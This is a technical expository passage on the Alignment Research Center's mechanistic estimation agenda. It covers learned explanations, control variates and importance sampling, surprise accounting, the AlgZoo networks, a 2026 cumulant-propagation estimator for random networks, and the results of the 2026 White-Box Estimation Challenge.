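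In the worst-case setting, the weights can be anything, including ones chosen to defeat the estimator. ARC then allows the most helpful advice of the permitted length, wherever it comes from. This separates whether a short explanation exists from whether anyone can find it.

The setting that matters for safety is the trained one. Let T be a training algorithm that turns a random seed s, which fixes the initial weights and the random choices of data, into finished weights T(s). ARC conjectures that there is an explaining algorithm E that turns the same seed into advice E(s), with

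$$\text{Time}(E) \le O(\text{Time}(T)).$$

So finding the advice can take at most a constant multiple of the compute used for the training run. The estimator must then match sampling on average over seeds. If E takes exactly as long as T, the total compute doubles, which ARC considers a small increase to avoid a catastrophe.

The other settings are extreme cases of this one. If T only draws random weights, E has no time to do anything interesting, and the advice can be empty. If T and E both have unlimited computation, T can find the worst weights and E can find the best advice.

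ARC has made some progress on the partly trained case, a network with one very wide, random hidden layer and a trained second layer. Before the final activation function, its output is

$$f(x) = \sum_j v_j\,\sigma(w_j \cdot x),$$

where the w's are random, the v's are trained and σ is the hidden layer's activation function. ARC approximates f by a polynomial and uses the polynomial's coefficients as the advice. It believes that a program could learn them during training. This is plausible, because each coefficient is a weighted sum of the v's, so every update to the v's implies a known update to the coefficients.

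The estimator must then calculate the mean, variance and higher cumulants of f from the coefficients, which involves an infinite sum. In 2025 ARC could approximate the sum by brute force if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, but it was still looking for an efficient method for layers that are large but not enormous.

### How much of the bitter lesson ARC accepts

ARC has long hoped to find explanations by learning. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* suggests that a precise goal for interpretability research would make it easier to automate with gradient descent and search. *Returning to ARC* (2026), by ARC's new executive director, goes further. It argues that mathematicians found thousands of interesting phenomena by hand and have reliably been able to explain them by hand. Gradient descent now finds much more complicated behaviour, so the paper argues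 that perhaps it can find the explanations too, once somebody knows how to set up the search.

The ARC researcher says it is "very loosely correct" to describe this as training a second model that is known to be honest. He expects that developers would use the explained model to align an ordinary neural network, then deploy the ordinary network for economic reasons.

This concedes much of Sutton's argument, because search and learning would supply nearly all the content of an explanation, on a scale that grows with the training run. People would still design the language of the advice, the score a good explanation must optimise, and the rules for turning advice into a number. Sutton's pattern could recur in these parts. If training builds structure that the language can't express, more computation won't recover it, and a network that reads the weights without that restriction might become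 more accurate.

Keeping the rules fixed lets people study them once for all networks. But correct rules can still give a wrong estimate if the advice is wrong, and ARC's estimator may have to use some advice without checking it. The learned part has a safer role in two established sampling techniques.

### Learned parts that can't bias an estimate

The first technique uses a control variate, a function g that imitates the network f and whose average we can calculate exactly. Instead of averaging f over N random inputs, we average the difference f − g and add back the known average of g. The expected result is

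$$\mathbb{E}[f-g] + \mathbb{E}[g] = \mathbb{E}[f] - \mathbb{E}[g] + \mathbb{E}[g] = \mathbb{E}[f].$$

This holds for every g with a finite average, even a badly trained one. The choice of g affects only the variance, which is Var(f − g)/N.

In the single-neuron example from the start, f(z) = max(z, 0) and s = 1, so the right answer is 0.399. A learning algorithm may choose any multiple of z as g, so the average of g is always exactly 0. The table compares a good choice of g with a terrible one.

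| Control variate g | Expected estimate | Variance of one run | Standard error after 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.399 | 0.341 | 0.0058 |
| z/2 | 0.399 | 0.091 | 0.0030 |
| −z | 0.399 | 2.341 | 0.0153 |

With g = z/2, the difference f − g is |z|/2, which varies less than f, so the same accuracy takes about a quarter as many runs as averaging f alone. With g = −z, it takes almost seven times as many runs as averaging f alone, but the estimate still converges to 0.399.

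g must be fixed before the samples are drawn, because fitting it to the same samples can introduce a bias. Its average must also be exact. Using 0.01 when the true average is 0 makes every estimate 0.01 too high on average, and further runs won't remove the error.

The second condition rules out most neural networks as control variates, since finding their average output is the original problem. It allows a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and normal inputs, because the formula s/√(2π) gives each neuron's average. A learning algorithm could train such a network to imitate a deeper one. Some entrants in ARC's 2026 contest also built control variates.

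An unbiased estimate can still be useless for rare failures. If g doesn't imitate them, the runs will usually contain no failures, as with plain sampling.

The other technique is importance sampling, which Wu and Hilton used on rare outputs. It deals with this problem by learning where to look. The learned part is the proposal q, which replaces the usual input distribution p. It cancels out of the weighted average:

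$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}f(x)\right] = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x) = \sum_x p(x)\,f(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[f(x)].$$

So a poor proposal doesn't bias the estimate either, provided that q gives some probability to every input on which the network can fail. But the sample variance can be far below the true variance if the events that contribute most to it never appear in the sample.

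Suppose a network fails on two separate kinds of input. Kind A has probability 10⁻⁶ and kind B has probability 9 × 10⁻⁶, so the true failure probability is 10⁻⁵. Training a learned proposal has revealed only A. The proposal draws half its inputs from A and half from the usual distribution, so B can still appear. Each failure from A then has a weight of about 2 × 10⁻⁶, and each from B has a weight of 2.

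About 500 of 1,000 runs will be failures from A, which give an estimate of 10⁻⁶. The chance of at least one failure from B is about 0.45%. So in more than 99% of attempts, the estimate is ten times too low, and the standard error calculated from the sample is only about 3% of the estimate. In the remaining attempts, a single failure from B raises the estimate to about 0.002, which is 200 times too high. The average over all attempts is still 10⁻⁵.

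A proposal that covered both kinds in proportion would give 10⁻⁵, with a true error of 3%, from the same 1,000 runs. Plain sampling would need about 100 million runs to reach the same error. Learning can therefore save a great deal of computation, but the user cannot tell from the sample which proposal they have. A guarantee about the average of many attempts is of little use to a developer who estimates the risk once, before deployment.

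Both techniques also generalise from the runs they sample, which ARC's rule for mechanistic estimators forbids. ARC therefore needs another way to tell whether a learned explanation is good.

### Judging an explanation by its surprise

ARC scores explanations in two ways. The practical one is to turn the explanation into an estimate, and compare its squared error with that of sampling for the same computation. The other is surprise accounting, which measures how much of a network's behaviour still looks like a coincidence once somebody has explained it. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads counts for 1 bit. The total for an explanation is

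$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* works through an eight-input circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that outputs TRUE on all 256 input combinations. With no explanation, we assign each output an even chance of being TRUE, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

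Next, noticing that the last gate is an OR adds 1 bit, since it could have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so each of the 256 outputs now contributes log₂(1/0.75), or 0.415 bits, and the total drops to about 107. The full explanation is that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other, so the OR of the two is always TRUE. Confirming this takes 15 checks on the NOT gates and 7 on pairs of AND and OR gates, at 1 bit each. The output is then no longer surprising, so the total is 1 + 15 + 7 = 23 bits.

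The score penalises explanations that just list the results, because a table of 256 outputs takes as many bits to write down as it saves. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network.

However, the number of bits depends on what one would have expected of a random circuit. If OR gates were three times as common as AND gates, noticing an OR gate would take 0.4 bits instead of 1. It is much less clear what a large trained network should be compared to.

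Surprise accounting matters for learned explanations because it gives gradient descent a number to minimise. ARC sketches a generic explanation with free parameters, such as a "same" or "different" label for each pair of wires in the circuit. An optimiser would adjust these parameters during the model's training to reduce the total surprise.

### AlgZoo

ARC's *AlgZoo* provides a collection of tiny trained networks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, for testing explanations. They are transformers and recurrent networks (networks that read a sequence one item at a time), trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The task ARC has studied longest is finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. A recurrent network with d hidden neurons that does this task on lists of n numbers has d + d² + nd parameters.

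| Hidden neurons | List length | Parameters | Accuracy | State of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | all but about 1 in 13,000 | complete, and far cheaper than sampling |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | more or less complete, and roughly matches sampling |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | partial, with no adequate estimate |

The smallest network has to pick the smaller of two numbers, x₀ and x₁. The difference between its two output scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with positive coefficients that depend on which of six regions the inputs fall into. In four of the regions, the coefficients guarantee a correct answer. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ should be equal but differ by about one part in 2¹¹, so the network is wrong on about 1/(2π × 2¹¹) of all inputs, or about 1 in 13,000. Computing this error rate from the weights took a handful of operations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands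 of runs. The explanation has a total surprise of about 40 bits.

This approach examines every region, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the network's depth. For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases. That isn't enough for the 432-parameter network, so ARC looked for neurons with functions it could recognise. One neuron approximately holds the largest number before the latest one, and another holds the amount by which the latest exceeds it. After the list 3, 1, 5, for example, they hold about 3 and 2. Three more neurons compare the latest number with the maximum of the whole list or of the list with one number left out.

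ARC learned enough from these five neurons to build a network by hand that reaches 99% accuracy, though it uses 22 hidden neurons instead of 16. But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network are densely connected, and ARC couldn't match them to the handmade version. ARC also has no good way to handle the small errors in its approximations, which get worse for the more complex neurons. So it knows a fair amount about the trained network but can't calculate the network's 95.3% accuracy from the weights.

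Sampling with ten thousand runs gives the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. This takes about 29 million multiplications, a fraction of a second on a laptop. ARC has published the problem as an open challenge. Because a single estimate could be right by luck, ARC proposes adding noise to the weights and averaging the squared error over many noisy versions. For most of the larger networks in the collection, including this one, ARC would consider matching sampling a major breakthrough.

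ARC has had more success with a small transformer trained to find the largest of several numbers. A heuristic explanation of this model gave estimates much closer to its true accuracy than the lower bounds researchers had been able to prove.

In all of these cases, people worked out the structure themselves, so the results are evidence about whether good explanations exist and how hard they are to use. They are little evidence about whether gradient descent can find those explanations. ARC sees the AlgZoo analysis mainly as a warm-up for an algorithmic method.

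### Steps with no working example

Nobody has carried out ARC's full plan on any trained network. Only the estimator without advice works so far, and it works for random networks. No program has yet recorded the structure of a network while all its layers were being trained, and the advice has no agreed format. No estimator that uses learned advice has matched sampling. The two-layer network comes closest, but it still lacks an efficient final step. ARC has also spent very little time on real-world inputs, whose distribution it would have to infer from examples. Training a model against the resulting estimate depends on all of this.

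Matolcsi's main doubt in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* is about how much compute the search for explanations would take. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting them. By most standards, an explanation that derived both facts from gravity would be better than one that treated them separately. But a search that favors such connections might use up its compute rediscovering Newton's laws and never reach the facts about deception. The search would have to explain only what the model itself has learned, and Matolcsi saw no way to define that.

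In 2026, ARC decided to explain everything that is purely computation. This makes that distinction unnecessary, but it also means the search has to succeed on everything at once.

ARC's executive director writes in *Returning to ARC* that good explanations very likely exist for whatever a network computes, but he puts the chance that finding them is tractable at "less than 50-50". He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the plan is going to fail, he sees a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

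## The hand-designed estimator of May 2026

In May 2026, Wu and colleagues published an estimator for random networks, the part of ARC's plan that already works. It uses the weights of a random MLP to estimate the network's average output over normally distributed inputs, without running the network on any input.

The networks have L hidden layers of n neurons each and no biases. Every weight is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, a standard way to initialise a network before training. The estimator has to give the right answer for the particular weights it receives, whereas most theory of random networks describes an average over all possible draws. Wu and colleagues average over draws only when they score the estimator's errors.

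### Carrying a distribution through the layers

The method, cumulant propagation, calculates the cumulants of each layer's activations from those of the layer before. Cumulants of order 1 are the neurons' means, and those of order 2 are their variances and covariances. A cumulant of order 3 involves three neurons, which may be the same neuron repeated:

$$\kappa_{ijk} = \mathbb{E}\big[(X_i-\mu_i)(X_j-\mu_j)(X_k-\mu_k)\big].$$

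The third cumulant of a single neuron's activation, divided by the cube of its standard deviation, is the skewness, which is positive if the distribution has a longer tail on the right. In a normal distribution every cumulant above order 2 is zero, so the higher cumulants measure how far the activations are from normal.

The calculation runs as follows.

1. Start with the inputs, which have means of 0, variances of 1 and no other cumulants.
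2. Multiply by the layer's weight matrix W. The means μ become Wμ, the covariance matrix Σ becomes WΣWᵀ, and a cumulant of order 3 takes three multiplications by W. This step is exact.
3. Apply the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and calculate the cumulants of the result approximately.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every hidden layer, multiply by the last weight matrix, and report the means.

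ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes this kind of algorithm as alternating between "deduction" steps, which do one part of a calculation exactly, and "projection" steps, which simplify the result before it becomes too large to handle.

The simplification works because the activations at each layer of a wide random network are nearly normal. Each neuron adds up n activations with random weights, and by the central limit theorem such a sum is close to normal when n is large. Third-order cumulants are typically about 1/n, and most higher-order ones are smaller. The user chooses the highest order K to track. With K = 2, the method treats each layer's activations as jointly normal.

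### The ReLU formula

Suppose that a neuron's weighted sum has mean m, standard deviation s and skewness g, and let a = m/s. Write Φ(a) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below a, and φ(a) for its density at a. Then the average after the ReLU is approximately

$$s\left[a\,\Phi(a) + \varphi(a) - \frac{g}{6}\,a\,\varphi(a)\right].$$

The first two terms are exact for a normal distribution. With a = 0 they give 0.399s, the value for a neuron in the first layer. The last term corrects for skewness. It comes from a general expansion, in which the correction is κ₃/6 times the third derivative, with respect to m, of the result for a normal distribution, where κ₃ = gs³. The first three derivatives of that result are Φ(a), φ(a)/s and −aφ(a)/s², and multiplying the third by gs³/6 gives the last term.

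If a = 0.5, g = 0.4 and s = 1, then Φ(a) is 0.6915 and φ(a) is 0.3521, so the answer for a normal distribution is 0.5 × 0.6915 + 0.3521, or about 0.698. The correction subtracts 0.4/6 × 0.5 × 0.3521, or about 0.012, which leaves 0.686. A gamma distribution (a standard lopsided distribution) shifted and scaled to the same mean, standard deviation and skewness has an exact average of 0.685 after the ReLU, so the correction removes about nine tenths of the error in this case.

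The ReLU raises the mean by setting negative values to zero. A distribution with positive skewness has a shorter left tail, so the ReLU raises its mean by less, and the correction is negative. A skewness of 0.4 is much larger than is usual in a wide random network, but even small errors in the means feed into every later layer.

To approximate the covariance between two different neurons after the ReLU, Wu and colleagues multiply their covariance before the ReLU by Φ(aᵢ)Φ(aⱼ), where each factor is roughly the probability that the neuron is switched on. If both neurons have mean 0, variance 1 and covariance 0.1 before the ReLU, the rule gives 0.025, while the exact value for jointly normal neurons is 0.0258. Covariances between different neurons shrink as the network gets wider, and the rule's error shrinks faster.

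A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, though, and this doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. The same rule gives a variance of 0.25, when the right answer is 0.341. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate such cases separately, using exact formulas for the averages of the ReLU's square and higher powers. When K is odd, they also track one number that summarises the cumulants of order K + 1. For K = 1, this number is the layer's total variance.

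When the researchers removed these details, the mean squared error no longer fell as the networks got wider, and the method couldn't compete with sampling. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had described the general algorithm in 2022, but it says it discovered the details only because it had made outperforming sampling the goal of its research.

### What each order costs

A layer of 256 neurons has 32,896 distinct variances and covariances, about 2.8 million distinct cumulants of order 3, and about 183 million of order 4. Multiplying all of these by the weights takes more computation than any other part of the basic algorithm.

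A "factorised" version avoids writing out all the cumulants. For order 3, it stores three matrices, A, B and C, and could rebuild any cumulant by multiplying their entries and adding up the products. To pass the cumulants through a layer with weights W, it only has to calculate WA, WB and WC. It gives the same estimate as the basic version and reduces the computation by a factor of about n. However, the matrices get wider with each layer, so the computation grows with the square of the depth.

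| Highest order K | FLOPs, basic version | FLOPs, factorised version | MSE in wide networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4n²L | same | proportional to 1/n |
| 2 | 7n³L | same | proportional to 1/n² |
| 3 | (7/3)n⁴L | 30n³L² | proportional to 1/n³ |
| 4 | (5/4)n⁵L | 24n⁴L² | proportional to 1/n⁴ |

The table shows only the largest term of each FLOP count. Running the network once takes about 2n²(L + 1) FLOPs. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, K = 1 therefore takes about as many FLOPs as two runs, and K = 2 about as many as several hundred.

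### The theorem

The main theorem concerns networks with a fixed number of layers, independent normal weights and polynomial activation functions. Let θ stand for the weights, M for the network, G for the estimator and ε for the error one is willing to accept. For every output i, as the width n grows, the factorised version achieves

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\Big[\big(G(\theta,\varepsilon)_i - \mathbb{E}_X[M_\theta(X)_i]\big)^2\Big] = O(\varepsilon^2) \quad\text{in time}\quad O\!\left(\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

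This holds if ε² shrinks at least as fast as 1/n², but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs for the same error, and each run takes about n² operations, so the total is about n²/ε², n times as many as the estimator needs. Even if ε² shrinks more slowly than 1/n², the basic version still matches sampling up to a constant factor.

The factor of n is the saving guaranteed for the least favourable error targets, and other targets can give a larger one. For a target of exactly 1/n³, the factorised version with K = 3 takes about n³ operations and sampling takes about n⁵, so the factorised version needs about n² times fewer. For a slightly stricter target, K has to rise to 4 and the factorised version takes about n⁴ operations. Sampling still takes about n⁵, so the factorised version needs only about n times fewer.

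The theorem doesn't cover ReLU networks, because ReLU has a kink and so isn't a polynomial. Wu and colleagues believe they could extend the proof with more work, but the expansion behind the ReLU formula has infinitely many terms, and they don't expect the sum to converge at any fixed width. They expect that the first few terms give a good approximation in a wide network, but that adding more can eventually make the estimate for a given network worse.

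ARC states the matching sampling principle for any architecture and any degree of precision, but the theorem covers only one architecture, at levels of precision tied to the network's width. Nobody knows whether a mechanistic estimator can match sampling on a network of fixed width as the budget grows without limit, or on networks whose depth grows with their width.

### Experiments

The experiments used ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers. Wu and colleagues treated the results of about 17 billion sample runs per network as the correct answers, and repeated each setting with five random draws of the weights.

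At width 256 with two hidden layers, the factorised versions had an error about 1,000 times lower than that of sampling with the same number of FLOPs. With four hidden layers, their error was about 10 to 100 times lower. With eight, their error was higher than that of sampling once K reached 4. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its inputs evenly, improved on plain sampling by a factor of 1 to 10.

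Depth hurts the method because each layer's approximation errors pass into the next. From a rough analysis and the measurements, Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows no faster than

$$c_K\left(\frac{L}{n}\right)^{K},$$

where the constant depends only on K. Doubling the depth would then multiply the error by up to 16 at K = 4. The factorised version's cost also rises about fourfold, while the cost of a sample run only doubles and the error of sampling doesn't change. So the advantage over sampling could fall by a factor of 32, enough to turn a lead of 10 at four layers into a deficit at eight. This fits the measurements. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that its methods break down as networks get deeper, and entrants in its contest went on to test them at greater depth.

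The estimator is also weak on narrow networks, especially deep ones. Tracking more cumulants can increase the error on these networks. The published charts leave out settings in which the error was more than ten times that of running the network once on a random input.

The method also generally did worse relative to sampling when measured in seconds rather than FLOPs, though on the researchers' GPUs it still beat sampling for networks with two hidden layers. This is partly because some of the code runs slowly in plain Python, and partly because the code repeats work that a better program would skip. The FLOP counts exclude this repeated work. For the most compute-intensive step of the basic version at K = 4, the official count is about 16% of the operations performed. Excluding the repetition is a reasonable way to compare algorithms, but a developer couldn't yet get the full reduction in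 computation in practice.

### Rare outputs and training

Wu and colleagues also tested rare outputs. They replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is a probability. The networks had width 256 and four hidden layers, including the threshold.

With K = 3, the estimator used about as many FLOPs as 5,695 sample runs. For probabilities below 1 in 5,695, plain sampling at that budget is worse than always estimating zero. The estimator had a relative error of under 30% for probabilities of around two in a million, about a hundred times below that threshold. It remained the best method tested down to about two in 100 million, below which no method was much better than always estimating zero.

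Skewness affects tail probabilities far more than averages. Under a normal distribution, the probability of being more than three standard deviations above the mean is 0.00135. A skewness of only 0.1 raises this to about 0.0019, an increase of more than 40%, but would change the average in the ReLU example by less than half a percent. One baseline used samples to estimate each final neuron's mean and variance, then assumed a normal distribution. Most of its error came from ignoring the higher cumulants. Another baseline also estimated the third cumulant from samples and did better, but cumulant propagation was still more accurate with similar computation.

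The same correction becomes unreliable far out in the tail. At five standard deviations, the normal probability is about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, and a skewness of −0.1 subtracts about 5.9 × 10⁻⁷, making the estimate negative. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because a threshold isn't a polynomial and a guarantee about absolute error is of little use for a probability much smaller than that error.

The comparison also omitted importance sampling, which searches for the inputs that cause rare outputs and was the most accurate method in Wu and Hilton's experiment on small language models. The result therefore shows that propagating cumulants can beat plain sampling and simple extrapolation from samples, but not whether it can beat importance sampling.

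Because the estimates are differentiable, one can also train a network against them. Wu and colleagues tried this on a small scale by training a student network with 8 neurons per hidden layer to imitate a random teacher with 16. They treated the two as one larger network that receives the same input twice. If A is an output of the teacher and B is the matching output of the student, the training loss is

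$$\mathbb{E}[(A-B)^2] = \big(\mathbb{E}[A]-\mathbb{E}[B]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B),$$

and cumulant propagation with K = 2 estimates every term on the right. The student learned, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training on random samples using similar computation. Wu and colleagues suggest that the estimator may have become less accurate as the student's weights stopped being random. They also point out that sampling errors are independent from one step to the next and tend to cancel, whereas the estimator's bias doesn't average out in this way.

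### Mathematics against brute force

For wide and fairly shallow random networks, a hand-derived method beat plain sampling, a general method that relies only on computation. This is at most a weak counterexample to the bitter lesson. Sutton favours search and learning, and sampling is neither. Wu and colleagues didn't test any estimator fitted to examples, even though training examples are easy to generate for random networks. They also chose a problem for which the mathematics was already well developed, since other researchers had been propagating means and covariances through neural networks for years.

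The result is stronger evidence against a different part of Sutton's argument, that methods built on human knowledge stop improving as computation grows. In the factorised version, going from K = 3 to K = 4 takes about n times as much computation and divides the error by about n. Sampling improves at the same rate, because n times as many runs also divide the mean squared error by n. So in a wide enough network, the hand-designed estimator gains from extra computation as quickly as sampling does and keeps its lead, which also grows with the network's width. The plateau Sutton describes appears only when the network is too narrow or too deep for further cumulants to help.

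### A base case for induction

A proof by induction shows that a statement holds for a starting case, and that if it holds for any case, it holds for the next. The Alignment Research Center sees random networks as part of the starting case, because every network has random weights before training. The "inductive step" would be a way to adapt the estimator after each gradient step so that it remains accurate, probably by updating its advice about the network's structure. With such a step, the estimator could remain accurate from initialisation to the end of training.

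The starting case is itself unfinished, since it doesn't yet include deep networks or inputs without a known formula, such as human text.

The inductive step is more doubtful, because training removes the randomness that makes the higher cumulants small. Suppose a neuron adds up 256 independent activations, each with the same skewness, and every weight is either 1/16 or −1/16. If the signs are random, the contributions to the skewness mostly cancel, and the sum typically has about 1/256 of the original skewness. If training makes all the signs positive, nothing cancels, and the sum has 1/16 of the original skewness. If training also turns the 256 activations into copies of one another, the sum is exactly as skewed as each of them. Its higher cumulants all stay large too, so stopping at K = 3 or K = 4 is no longer justified.

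The estimator would need to identify which of the many higher cumulants had become important. Wu and colleagues suggest treating the weights as a structured part, which training has selected, plus a random part. The Alignment Research Center has a related idea, which is to look for a more structured distribution from which the trained weights could plausibly have been drawn at random. It concedes that this doesn't quite work as stated. For example, a network might begin by applying a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but hard to reverse, to its own weights. The structure that matters might then be in the function's output and not in the weights.

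The analogy with induction is also imperfect, because each step of a valid inductive proof is exact, while each approximate update may add a little error. If each of 100,000 training steps increased the error by 0.01%, the final error would be about 22,000 times the original. Developers could compare the estimates with samples during training, which would reveal large errors for common outputs but not for rare ones.

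Results on small trained networks have not been very encouraging so far. ARC has only partly explained a 432-parameter network. Because this network is trained and narrow, neither the randomness of the weights nor the central limit theorem helps much in estimating its accuracy.

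## The 2026 estimation contest and its rankings

Wu and colleagues compared their estimator only with methods they ran themselves. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) and AIcrowd run the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, in which anyone can try to do better on the same kind of network by any method. When ARC announced the contest, it wrote that it "strongly" expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely, as they do on wide, shallow networks.

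Contestants submit a program that receives a network's weights and has to return the average output of every neuron. AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* specifies that only the error in the last layer counts towards the score. The networks have changed shape from round to round:

| | Warm-up | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 256 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers | 8 | 32 | 16 |
| Depth divided by width | 1/32 | 1/8 | 1/64 |
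| FLOP budget per network | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | 2⁴¹, about 2.2 × 10¹² |
| Network runs that the budget buys | about 65,000 | about 65,000 | about 65,500 |
| Prizes | none | $50,000 | $100,000 |

First place is worth $25,000 in Phase 1 and $50,000 in Phase 2. Both phases also have a prize for the best algorithmic idea, which doesn't have to come from the most accurate entry. Winners must release their code under an open-source licence.

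According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), the sampling that produced the reference answers used about 15,000 times the contest budget, which implies about a billion runs per network. Two participants inferred the same number by comparing the published first-layer answers with those given by the exact formula.

A program called flopscope counts the FLOPs. In Phase 1, contestants could also compute outside flopscope, but AIcrowd converted the time this took into FLOPs at an unfavourable rate. A tenth of a second counted as about 10¹⁰ FLOPs, or 4% of the budget. In Phase 2, AIcrowd prohibits outside computation.

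If a program exceeds the budget or crashes on a network, the grader replaces its answer with zeros. The average squared output of these networks is about 1, so one failure among 50 networks adds about 0.02 to the average error, while good entries have errors below 0.000001. To avoid such a failure, one participant, pranay212, used 56,000 pairs of inputs instead of 65,536, although the full set was more accurate.

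### The score

For each network, the grader multiplies the mean squared error by the share of the budget that the program used. The share counts as at least a tenth. If C is the computation used and B is the budget, then

$$\text{score} = \text{MSE} \times \max\!\left(0.1, \frac{C}{B}\right).$$

Lower scores are better. For a pure sampler, let V be the variance of one run, c the cost of one run and N the number of runs. The error is V/N and the computation is cN, so above the floor

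$$\text{score} = \frac{V}{N} \times \frac{cN}{B} = \frac{Vc}{B}.$$

N cancels out, so a sampler with 6,500 runs gets the same score as one with 65,000. Its error is ten times higher, but its multiplier is ten times lower. With fewer than 6,500 runs, the multiplier stays at 0.1 while the error keeps growing, so the score gets worse. A contestant who samples can improve only by using less compute per run or by choosing inputs whose average varies less.

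In Phase 1, c was about 4.2 million FLOPs. A participant estimated V at 0.0405, which gives a score of 6.2 × 10⁻⁷. The sampler that the grader runs for comparison scored 6.47 × 10⁻⁷.

Many formulas, by contrast, use less than a tenth of the computation budget, and reducing computation below that level doesn't improve the score. To improve further, a contestant has to find a way to use the spare computation to make the estimates more accurate.

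### Phase 1: sampling in front

Most public information about the entries comes from the contestants themselves. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) sorted the published write-ups by method with a language model's help. The sample is selective because prizes for the best score give contestants a reason to keep their methods private. One contestant found that 864 graded submissions had better scores than their own, and nearly all of these were undocumented.

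The table gives public scores, mostly as reported in *A technique census of Phase 1*.

| Entry | Method | MSE | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ednacob | unpublished | 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Team Puffi | evenly spread inputs, analytic correction | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| kaileh57 | evenly spread inputs | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| pranay212 | evenly spread inputs, neurons sorted by type | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
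| Team SOX | sampling, neurons sorted by type | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Grader's comparison | plain sampling | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Team Puffi, second entry | cumulant propagation, no sampling | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ |

Structured sampling led the documented entries, and the organisers also report that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. Team Puffi provides the cleanest comparison, since the same people built both of its entries. Their sampler scored 18 times better than their cumulant method. The leading entry remains unexplained. (Two entries had even lower scores, but they disappeared from the leaderboard in a final rescore.)

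Analytic methods did badly because the networks were deep. Propagating only means and covariances leaves an error of at least about 9 × 10⁻⁷, whatever the budget. In practice the error was higher, mainly because the means drift. One participant measured an error of 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ with true means and propagated variances, but 7.1 × 10⁻⁵ with true variances and propagated means. Another explained the drift by showing that an error in the means stays about the same size as it passes through each layer, so the errors from all 32 layers add up.

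Tracking third cumulants helps in shallow networks, but the gain shrinks with depth. When hyojun_kwon ran ARC's reference code at several depths, the gain fell from 46 times at depth 4 to 1.3 times at depth 32, where the method was also unstable. Successive doublings of the depth multiplied the error by 3.1, 7.9 and 11.8. The last factor exceeds the eightfold growth expected if the error were proportional to (L/n)³, the form of the upper limit that Wu and colleagues conjectured. At depth 32, multiplying the two-moment estimate by a fitted constant of 0.992 did about as well as tracking third cumulants, with a five-hundredth of the computation.

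Sampling error also falls with depth. In the first layer, each neuron's weighted sum has variance 2, so by the formula for a single neuron its output has variance 0.341 × 2, or about 0.68. By layer 32 the variance is about 0.04, because random ReLU layers make the outputs for different inputs more and more alike. The same number of runs therefore gives a mean squared error about 17 times lower in the last layer than in the first.

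### Evenly spread inputs

The strongest documented samplers choose their inputs by a mathematical construction instead of drawing them independently. It works in three steps.

First, they separate an input's length from its direction. A ReLU network without biases has the property that doubling the input doubles the output, and likewise for any other positive factor. The length and direction of a normal random vector are independent, so

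$$\mathbb{E}[M(X)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert X\rVert\big] \times \mathbb{E}\big[M(U)\big],$$

where U is a random direction of length 1. The average length is known exactly, and for 256 inputs it is about 15.98. Only the average over directions remains.

Second, they spread the directions evenly. For example, the average of x₁⁴ over all directions in two dimensions is 3/8. The four directions along the axes give 1, 1, 0 and 0, an average of 1/2. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives four more directions, each with x₁⁴ = 1/4. The average of all eight is exactly 3/8.

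In 256 dimensions, the same idea requires 129 sets of axes. Each set has 256 perpendicular directions, and any two directions from different sets meet at nearly a right angle, with a cosine of 1/16 or −1/16. Kerdock codes, a type of error-correcting code, supply 128 of the sets, and the coordinate axes are the last. Using each direction and its opposite gives 129 × 256 × 2 = 66,048 inputs. Averaging over these inputs is exact for any polynomial of degree 5 or less. A ReLU network isn't a polynomial, so some error remains.

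Third, they reduce the computation. Running the network on 66,048 inputs in the ordinary way would slightly exceed the budget. But every entry in the Kerdock directions is 1/16 or −1/16, so a fast algorithm can process them in the first layer with eight rounds of additions and subtractions. In later layers, contestants skip neurons that never switch on and use Strassen's method, which multiplies matrices with fewer multiplications than usual.

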